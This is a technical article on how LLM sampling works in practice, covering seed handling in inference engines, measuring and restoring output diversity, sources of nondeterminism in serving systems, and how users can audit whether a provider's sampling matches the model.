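Sharing failures can also remove useful differences in reward between rollouts. Under tool failures, every rollout received the same reward in 52% to 54% of the groups with shared failures, compared with about 13% of the other groups. If a broken tool makes a task impossible for all eight rollouts, the group provides no signal.

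### What engines do with a fixed seed

Fixing the seed doesn't spread samples out, and its effect on a request for several samples depends on the engine. In vLLM's source code, each sample in a request gets its own seed, counting up from the caller's number. A request for four samples with seed 42 therefore uses seeds 42 to 45, and the samples are ordinary independent draws.

If the next request sends the same prompt with seed 43, it uses seeds 43 to 46, so three of its four samples repeat earlier ones. Callers can avoid this by spacing their seeds at least as far apart as the number of samples per request.

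SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 whenever the caller doesn't choose one, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, so sending the same prompt eight times produces eight identical responses, even at a temperature of 0.8. SGLang advises callers to give each request a different seed when they need varied rollouts, for example in GRPO.

Arithmetic sampling needs a sampler that adds up the token probabilities and carries a rescaled random number from one step to the next. Most engines use the Gumbel method instead, so choosing seeds is not enough to implement arithmetic sampling in them.

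### When to link samples

Spreading samples is worth trying when outputs are short, a program can check them, and the number of attempts is close to 1/p on many of the problems. A fair test compares linked and independent sets of the same size over many repetitions. If the test shows little gain, the outputs probably differ in wording more than in approach, and tuning the temperature is simpler.

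Shared noise works well for comparing closely related models, such as a model before and after compression. It is also an alternative to lowering the temperature when the goal is consistent replies to reworded questions. Sharing failures in agent training is still experimental, and the number of groups that lose their training signal is worth tracking.

Independent samples are the better default for long chains of thought, voting, and any analysis that uses standard formulas. They also show how much replies would vary between users, which linked samples can exaggerate or hide.

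Accidental seed reuse can do serious damage. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts. A thousand independent attempts include a success 99% of the time. If the thousand attempts use only 100 different seeds, the figure is 39%. These signs suggest that seeds are repeating:

- **Identical text.** At ordinary temperatures, long independent answers to the same prompt almost never match word for word. Rounding differences on the server can make copies diverge partway through, so it helps to look for long identical openings as well as complete duplicates.
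- **No benefit from more attempts.** Pass@k stays close to pass@1, or stops rising once k reaches the number of different seeds.
- **Suspicious agreement.** Votes become unanimous even on hard questions.
- **Groups without signal.** In reinforcement learning, almost every group has equal rewards, whatever the difficulty of the prompt.

Using one seed for every question in a benchmark is harder to notice, because different questions get different answers anyway. The programming test with Mistral showed that shared noise can push replies to different questions towards the same style. If that style affects correctness, the scores rise and fall together from one seed to the next, and the usual error bar is too small. Using and recording a separate seed for each attempt at each question avoids both problems. A comparison between two models can use the same list of seeds for both.

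## Getting varied answers to open-ended prompts

A model often repeats one idea in new words when a prompt has no single right answer, such as a request for a story, a slogan or an opinion. This can happen even when each reply is sampled with a different random seed. Raising the temperature does little to help before the text starts to become incoherent. Asking for several different answers in one reply usually works better, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context.

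### Wording, meaning and approach

Suppose four people ask a model how to raise money for a school library, and it gives these replies:

- Hold a bake sale in the school hall.
- Parents could sell homemade cakes after class.
- Why not set up a stall with biscuits and muffins?
- Invite families to buy pastries on Friday.

Distinct-2, a common measure of variety in wording, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The four replies here score 100% because no sequence repeats, even though they all contain the same idea.

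Now suppose the replies are "Hold a bake sale", "Hold a book fair", "Hold a fun run" and "Hold a raffle". Distinct-2 drops to 73% because "hold a" repeats, although the set now has four ideas. The replies vary in meaning but all take the same approach, holding an event. Applying for a grant would be a different approach.

Researchers usually compare the meanings of replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The approach a reply takes is harder to measure automatically, so a person or a model has to label each reply.

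Two useful figures to calculate from the labels are the share of the most common idea and the effective number of ideas, which is e raised to the entropy of the shares. The effective number is 3 for three equally common ideas and 1.2 for two ideas with shares of 95% and 5%.

### What temperature does to a rare idea

Suppose a model is writing a metaphor about time. Its first choice leads it to compare time to a river with probability 95% and to a thief with probability 5%. At every later step, one suitable token has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1% equally.

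| Temperature | Thief instead of river | Unsuitable token at a later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 32% |
| 2 | 19% | 76% |

At T = 2, the model still chooses the river four times out of five, though most of the later tokens are nonsense. Even at T = 1.2, almost three-quarters of metaphors with 20 later tokens contain at least one unsuitable token. Wording varies much more easily because synonyms often already have similar probabilities.

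Truncation removes the nonsense but can also remove the thief. At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the river, because the river's 95% probability exceeds 90%. Min-p with a threshold of 0.1 does the same, because the thief's 5% is less than a tenth of the river's 95%. If the sampler applies temperature first, either rule keeps the thief only above a temperature of about 1.3.

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found a similarly weak effect. In stories generated at different temperatures, higher temperatures correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. The models are now old, but temperature is still applied using the same arithmetic.

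### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues designed min-p to make high temperatures usable. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that should continue with "light". The probability of that word is 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water", "moisture" and "a".

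Later measurements confirm that min-p controls the tail of unlikely tokens better than top-p. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p kept from 2 to about 90,000, while the number that min-p kept rose from 1 to 14.

Nguyen and colleagues also claimed that min-p improves both quality and variety. Their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K show why that claim is harder to support:

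| Temperature | Top-p accuracy | Min-p accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 6.2% |

Min-p has a large lead at temperature 1.5, but both methods do far better at 0.7, so a user who can choose the temperature has no reason to use 1.5 for this task.

The evidence on creative writing came mainly from human ratings, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The original paper had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer et al. compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons in all. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one comparison, on quality at T = 3, favoured min-p at the 5% level.

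Nguyen and colleagues then added the missing scores and ran a second human study. According to the critics, min-p had an advantage in that study only at settings where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than at others.

The critics also ran 18 models on GSM8K, giving each sampler the same number of settings to try. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post on the dispute that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did better for two models. La Rosa cites a separate evaluation in which top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another at T = 1.0, and their scores diverged only above T = 2.

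Min-p is useful protection at high temperatures, but there is no good evidence that it gives better or more varied writing than an ordinary sampler at a well-chosen temperature. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) points out that most truncation rules keep the top part of the same ranked list, so for any two of these rules, one set of tokens contains the other. Choosing between them is mostly a matter of choosing where to cut the list, which doesn't change the order of the tokens.

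XTC, short for "exclude top choices", instead removes tokens from the top of the list. When several tokens have a probability above a threshold, it removes all but the least likely of them. *XTC* (2026) tested the method on 24 creative prompts with a compressed Gemma 3 27B model, drawing eight samples per prompt. XTC beat plain sampling, higher temperature and top-p on all six measures of diversity and repetition, but those measures don't show whether the writing was as good. With a threshold of 10%, XTC also wouldn't help with the river at T = 1, because the thief's 5% is below the threshold and XTC would exclude nothing.

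### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence of repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested 100 of them. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times at T = 1.0 with top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

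Jiang and colleagues call their settings "maximally aggressive sampling", but top-p 0.9 makes them less random than plain sampling at T = 1. They also tried min-p at T = 2, and 61% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8.

A larger problem is the baseline for these figures. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared pairs of answers that offered different ideas for the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The 61% in the min-p test is two to three times as high, so some of the repetition is real, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't prove that two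 answers share an idea.

According to Jiang and colleagues, models asked for a metaphor about time gave two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%, and some answers offered several metaphors. The two-cluster description was wrong, and one idea dominated even more than it suggested.

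Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so answers on other topics may vary more. Neither group has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might make the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

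### How training narrows the output

A base model, which has only been pretrained, usually writes more varied text than the finished assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked this loss of variety across 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The study drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the outputs varied in meaning. The table gives each training stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

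| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's training examples came from just two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct training started from the Think model after its first training stage, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that the training examples were an important cause of the loss, although the two data sets also differed in other ways.

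Measures of wording can be misleading about how varied stories are. From the base model to the final Think model, the stories' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Switching reasoning off didn't restore variety in the final answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is run can't fix the problem alone. But turning off reasoning is only one such change, and they drew all the outputs at T = 0.6. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers chat software puts around each message also narrow the output, even at high temperatures.

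Human taste may be another cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a base model. If training rewards typical text with strength α, and β is how strongly it holds the model to its original probabilities, then for equally good answers:

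new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Suppose α is 0.57, β is 0.1, and two equally good ideas start at 60% and 40%. Then γ is 6.7, and training turns the 60/40 split into 94/6. Restoring the original split at that choice would take a temperature of 6.7. The example shows how a mild preference can create a gap too large for any usable temperature to close. The exact temperature is only illustrative, because the estimates of α use the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer.

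### Whether narrow output is better output

Training can narrow a model's output by removing wrong answers, but how much of the narrowing this explains varies by task. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all outputs with the loss among correct ones. When they excluded wrong outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on following precise formatting instructions.

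A language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Stories from the versions trained only with reinforcement learning were about as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only half the time.

Quality rose while variety fell, but this doesn't show that one required the other. Training also taught the models to follow the prompt and finish a story. A judge who reads only one story from each model can't notice that the next 15 have the same plot.

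The ratings that Zhang and colleagues studied give some support to the claim that users prefer typical answers. But when Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, the raters often disagreed about which was better. If 60% of users prefer one style and 40% prefer another, a model that always uses the first style will win most comparisons but still disappoint the other 40%.

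A model whose answers vary little may therefore suit someone who wants one good poem, but it is a poor source of 50 product names and can misrepresent a public whose members disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think model had lost 78% of the base model's variety after its first training stage.

### Asking for several answers

If each separate request has a 95% chance of returning the river metaphor, five requests will all return it 77% of the time. If one prompt asks for five different metaphors, a response that repeats the river doesn't follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers in one prompt and has the model write a probability next to each. The model generates these numbers as text, so they needn't match the probabilities that the sampler uses.

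In creative-writing tests, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as a direct request. On poems, the base version of a model called Tulu 3 scored 45% for variety. After preference training, the model scored 11% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. Prompts can therefore recover much, but not all, of the variety lost in training.

It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

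| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| List of five | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| List of five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all of the gain. Also asking for probabilities seemed to add more for poems and stories, but those differences are uncertain because there were only about 30 pairs per method and task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones if simply asked for all of them, and 87% if also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

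Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when one reply has to contain too many answers, and that it drops more for smaller models. A product that asks for a list but shows each user only one answer should pick that answer at random. The first item is probably the model's usual answer, so always taking it could undo the gain in variety.

Rewording the request is easier, but the evidence for it is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. All five spread the answers' embeddings further apart. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. They didn't establish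 whether the answers stayed as good.

### Testing a change

1. **Choose the kind of variety.** Advertising copy may need only new wording, while brainstorming needs new ideas or approaches. It also matters whether one user should see the variety or whether different users should get different answers.
2. **Collect a baseline.** Thirty prompts from real use, with 20 answers each and a separate seed for every answer, are enough for a first test. Every setting needs the same number of answers, because larger sets tend to contain more ideas.
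3. **Measure it.** Distinct-2 is enough for wording. For ideas or approaches, someone who doesn't know which setting produced each answer should label them. A language model can do most of this if a person checks a sample. The main results are the most common idea's share and the effective number of ideas, calculated per prompt and then averaged.
4. **Change one thing at a time.** Useful comparisons are temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 with the same truncation, a reworded prompt, a list of five with one answer picked at random, and a different model. Where a model has no working temperature setting, the prompt is the main control left.
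5. **Check quality separately.** Blind comparisons of single answers show whether quality has dropped. The share of incoherent or off-topic answers needs its own count, because nonsense raises most measures of variety.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of answers per prompt. If the change in the most common idea's share of answers varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 30 prompts are enough to reliably detect an average change of about 10 points.

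If a higher temperature raises Distinct-2 but leaves the top idea's share unchanged, only the wording has become more varied. If asking for lists brings out good new ideas, the model could already produce them and changing the prompt is enough. If the same idea dominates the lists too, another model is worth trying, though even models from different companies may produce the same idea most often.

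Teams that can edit an open model's weights can also replace some of the finished model's layers with the original pretrained ones. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), this produced more varied answers than the unmodified models on questions with many valid answers, while keeping most answers correct. The result held in three model families, and the method still helped when combined with Verbalized Sampling.

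## Checking what the serving system does to sampling

Setting the temperature to 1 and supplying a seed gives a caller only partial control over the output. The server fills in any settings that the request left out, groups the request with those of other users, and computes the token scores on whatever hardware is free. A sampler then picks the tokens, and it may draft several tokens ahead or embed a watermark. Any of these steps can change the text without producing an error.

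Some changes to the serving system give the caller a different reply but leave each kind of reply as common as before over many runs. Others change how common each kind of reply is, so the model in effect behaves differently. Repeating a request can reveal the first type of change but may miss the second, because output can repeat perfectly even when the frequencies have shifted.

### How rounding changes a word

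Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a demonstration from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

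A graphics processor's many parallel cores may finish in a different order each time, but when a model generates text, this normally doesn't affect the order of addition. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times also gave identical results down to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that the cores' finishing order makes replies change.

The cause is the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the rounding looks random to the caller.

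To measure the effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

After one token changes, the rest of the text usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server that batched them. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, they almost never had the same token at the same position. Longer replies are therefore much more likely to differ between runs.

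Greedy decoding can pick a different token on a repeat run only when two tokens are nearly tied, and reasoning models produce many near-ties. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

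Sampling would have been less sensitive than greedy decoding at this step. With inverse-CDF sampling at T = 1 and the same random number in both runs, the two picks would differ only about 4% of the time. But a long reply can still differ between runs under either method. Greedy decoding can change its pick only where the top tokens are nearly tied, while a seeded sampler has a small chance of changing its pick at every step with more than one plausible token.

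In mixture-of-experts models, outputs can depend more directly on other people's requests. Some systems limit how many tokens each specialised sub-network can take at once. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the sub-networks a token passes through can then depend on what else is in the batch. Exact arithmetic alone wouldn't remove this dependence.

### The same model on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice, stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. The table shows how much the results varied between set-ups, as standard deviations:

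| Model and format | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Reply length on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B, BF16 | 9.2 points | 1.0 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B, FP16 | 5.7 points | 1.1 points | 5,990 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B, FP32 | 0 | 0.1 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, BF16 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

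A spread of nine points could arise by chance, even if no hardware makes the model worse, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If a model solved each problem half the time, chance alone would give the score of a single run a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Moving a greedy run to other hardware therefore affected the score much as drawing a new sample would.

The tests with sampling fit this reading. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16, the average AIME score varied between six set-ups by 1.7 points over 16 runs and by 0.4 points over 64. Chance alone could produce differences of up to 2.3 and 1.1 points, respectively. These averages show no sign that any set-up changed the model's underlying accuracy, although Yuan and colleagues treat numerical precision as a source of variance in addition to sampling.

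The finding matters most for people who report a single greedy run as if its score were exact. If one method beats another by five points on AIME, the gap may come from a difference in batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. An alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model's replies differed between set-ups for over 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32 and less than 3.4% with LayerCast.

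### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Higher precision makes changed tokens rare. Batch-invariant kernels prevent them on a given machine by keeping the order of addition the same for each request, whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest approach is to use one configuration for every batch size, even where another would be faster. Attention, the step that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, is harder because the list of earlier tokens keeps growing. Engines often divide this list into enough equal pieces to keep the processor busy. A list of 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another.

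Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so the same list always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The engine must also store new entries alongside the old ones before attention starts, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the server had processed the prompt all at once or in parts.

These restrictions slow the server. In the company's own test, generating 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large batches.

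They also measured a much larger loss, 56%, when only one request needed repeatable output:

| Requests running together | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | 845 |
| 11 ordinary | 931 |
| 10 ordinary and 1 deterministic, SGLang | 415 |
| 10 ordinary and 1 deterministic, LLM-42 | 911 |

When one user wants repeatable output, SGLang has to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, which also slows the other ten users' requests. The slowdown depends on how well engineers have tuned the kernels. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication in this study ran up to 63% slower than the standard version, while Thinking Machines Lab had reported a performance loss of about 20% in its own comparison.

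#### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42 avoids most of this cost by generating tokens with the fast kernels and checking them later. It works like this:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the size is the same, so this pass gives the same result on every run.
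3. If the tokens match, the server releases them. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and continues from there.
4. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, so that rounding differences from the fast pass can't affect later tokens.

Checking many tokens at once uses the processor efficiently, but the server has to discard more work when it finds a mismatch. The server had to generate about 7% extra tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests in the same pass.

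Even when every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It also works above temperature 0, because it uses SGLang's seeded sampler. The tests covered only Llama 3.1 8B, so the overhead for mixture-of-experts models, where numerical noise tends to be larger, is unknown.

### Changes that shift the frequencies

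The sampling settings are the first thing to check, because default temperatures differ between providers. Some models have no working temperature control, so the provider chooses the distribution and could change it without telling anyone.

A hidden truncation rule is just as easy to miss. In the three-token example, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a top-p of 0.85 removes the third token and raises the others to 67% and 33%. A caller who requested T = 1 and assumed there was no truncation would never see the third token in the samples, and so would underestimate the 10% probability the model gives it.

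#### Faulty samplers and compressed models

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its service had gone undetected for weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the fault systematically stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code.

Blocking the first token in the example would change the 60/30/10 split to 75/25 between the other two tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler would return the second token every time, so a test that only checked for identical replies would still pass.

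The same open model can also give different results when different companies serve it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool use was 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. These percentages come from coarse statistics and don't identify the cause.

Quantization is one possible cause of such differences. It changes the token scores in the same way on every run, so drawing more samples doesn't average the error away. The effect on any one token can be small. Karvonen and colleagues often found that over 95% of tokens still matched the correct version when the set-up had minor faults, so a few replies can easily look normal.

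#### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft a few tokens, typically two to eight, which the full model then checks together. The standard method doesn't change how often each token is sampled. If the full model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the server keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). Otherwise it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to p − q.

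Suppose the draft model gives the three tokens probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. When it proposes the first token, the server keeps it three-quarters of the time, which lowers that token's total to 60%. The server always keeps the other two. In the 20% of steps where it rejects the first token, it draws a replacement, choosing the second token three times as often as the third. This raises their totals to 30% and 10%, the correct values.

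A relaxed version saves more time by accepting any drafted token whose probability under the full model meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the server would accept every draft in this example. The caller would then get the small model's 80/15/5 split while believing that the tokens were sampled from the full model.

Even exact speculative decoding can change the text a given seed produces, because the server uses random numbers to accept or reject drafts as well as to choose tokens. A caller who sees different text after an engine update can't tell from one reply whether the token frequencies have changed.

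#### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's text. One way to create one is to compute the sampler's Gumbel noise from the key and the last few tokens, instead of drawing fresh noise. Someone with the key can then recompute the noise and check whether the text contains unusually many tokens that the noise favoured.

Each token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys. But the key stays the same between requests, so the same recent tokens always produce the same noise. Repeating a prompt can then return the same reply at T = 1, whatever seed the caller supplies, and a vote or best-of-n search would be run on copies of that reply.

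Other watermarks raise the scores of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, which directly changes how often tokens are sampled. Adding 1 to the second token's score in the example would raise its probability from 30% to 54%. If the selection changes with context, some shifts cancel out over a long text, but they can still affect a single important choice, such as whether an agent escalates a case.

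| Change in the server | Text from a known seed | Frequencies over many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch size or processor | Same until two options are nearly tied | Almost unchanged above temperature 0 |
| Exact speculative decoding | May change completely | Unchanged |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | May change completely | Shift towards the draft model |
| Different temperature or truncation | Changes at some tokens | Shift |
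| Quantization | Changes at a few tokens | Shift, often slightly |
| Watermark that supplies the noise | Changes completely | Repeated contexts get the same draw |
| Watermark that raises some scores | Changes at some tokens | Shift |

### Whether deterministic inference does harm

Joshi and colleagues say in their title that "deterministic inference kills". As evidence, they compare one greedy reply with several replies sampled at moderate temperatures:

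| Test | One greedy reply | Several sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling sentiment and sarcasm | 8 to 22 points lower for most models | Majority vote of 16 |
| Following instructions for a summary, Llama 3 | 48% succeed | 64% succeed, choosing the best of 8 |
| Three reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 67% correct | 82% have a correct reply among 16 |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 6% get a harmful reply | 32% get a harmful reply among 8 |

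They also reworded the questions in four older language tests. For most of the 17 models, voting over ten samples kept more of its original accuracy than greedy decoding did. GPT-4o, for example, kept 87% to 93% of its accuracy with voting and 75% to 84% with greedy decoding.

It is unclear how much of this was actually measured. The reasoning table's caption calls its values "simulated", the safety table's caption refers to "our simulations", and a figure on labelling accuracy is marked as a placeholder. These numbers illustrate the argument but aren't good evidence for the size of any effect.

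The comparisons also give sampling more chances. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if any of 16 replies is right, so sampling would beat a single reply even if greedy decoding were the best way to produce one. In the summary test, the system chose among eight candidates using the same scores that later decided whether the summary succeeded, so the result shows what a perfect selector could do rather than what a user would get.

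None of these comparisons turns batch-invariant kernels on or off. Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism those kernels provide, perhaps because Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated them at temperature 0. But greedy decoding itself removes the variety. As the first section explained, repeatable computation still allows varied samples if each has its own seed.

Rounding noise would be a poor source of variety. It split the Feynman replies 992 to 8 where they first differed, and the split depended on the server's load. A caller who wants to know how confident the model is about "Queens" would learn more from token probabilities or ordinary sampling.

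Lower throughput is a better argument against deterministic servers. If batch-invariant kernels reduce throughput by 24% to 36%, the computing time that used to produce 16 samples produces only 10 to 12, which leaves less variety for a vote or a search. The slowdown is also a reason to make repeatable computation optional, as in LLM-42, where it is off unless a user turns it on for a request.

The two sides disagree less in practice than the title suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, checking software updates and reinforcement learning that needs exact probabilities. Their warning still applies to a team that judges a model from one greedy reply per prompt, because one reply doesn't show how often the model would do something else.

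### An audit of the server

Anyone who can send requests can run a basic audit. Stronger tests need a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can run them on open models, but only the provider can run them on closed ones.

#### Repeat the request

A useful first test is to send one prompt 50 times at temperature 0, sometimes alone and sometimes during heavy traffic, and record how many different replies come back and where they first differ. The prompt should ask for a long reply, because short ones may end before any difference appears.

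Fifty identical replies don't prove that the server is deterministic. If 8 replies in 1,000 differ, as at the first split in the Feynman test, all 50 replies will be identical about two-thirds of the time.

The next step is to repeat the prompt at T = 1 without a seed. Identical long replies suggest that the server uses a fixed default seed, returns stored replies, ignores the temperature or applies a watermark that controls the sampling noise. With a fixed seed, the replies should match. If they differ within the first few tokens on most runs, the server is probably ignoring the seed. If they differ only after hundreds of tokens, rounding is the more likely cause.

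#### Compare the frequencies with a reference

To detect a shift, the auditor needs to know the expected frequencies. For an open model, a trusted copy gives the exact probabilities. The simplest test uses prompts with one-token answers. If the correct probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, about 230 replies are enough to reliably distinguish a temperature of 0.7 from a temperature of 1. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1 takes about 4,000 replies.

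Longer replies provide more evidence per request. The auditor can run them through the trusted copy and compute the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the copy gives each token. In the three-token example, the expected value is 0.90 at T = 1, but 0.69 if the server is using T = 0.5. This check does not require a shared seed.

A dishonest provider can defeat this test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average cross-entropy matched that of the correct model. Detection based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing.

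Users of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare against, but they can save a few hundred replies to fixed prompts and collect a new set each month with the same settings. A clear difference between sets shows that something has changed, but users can't tell from the reply frequencies alone whether it was the model, a default setting or a fault.

#### Replay a known seed

Token-DiFR, the replay test by Karvonen and colleagues from the first section, is much stricter because it checks each token against the noise that should have produced it. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the reply again. It then adds the noise from the known seed to find which token should have been chosen at each position.

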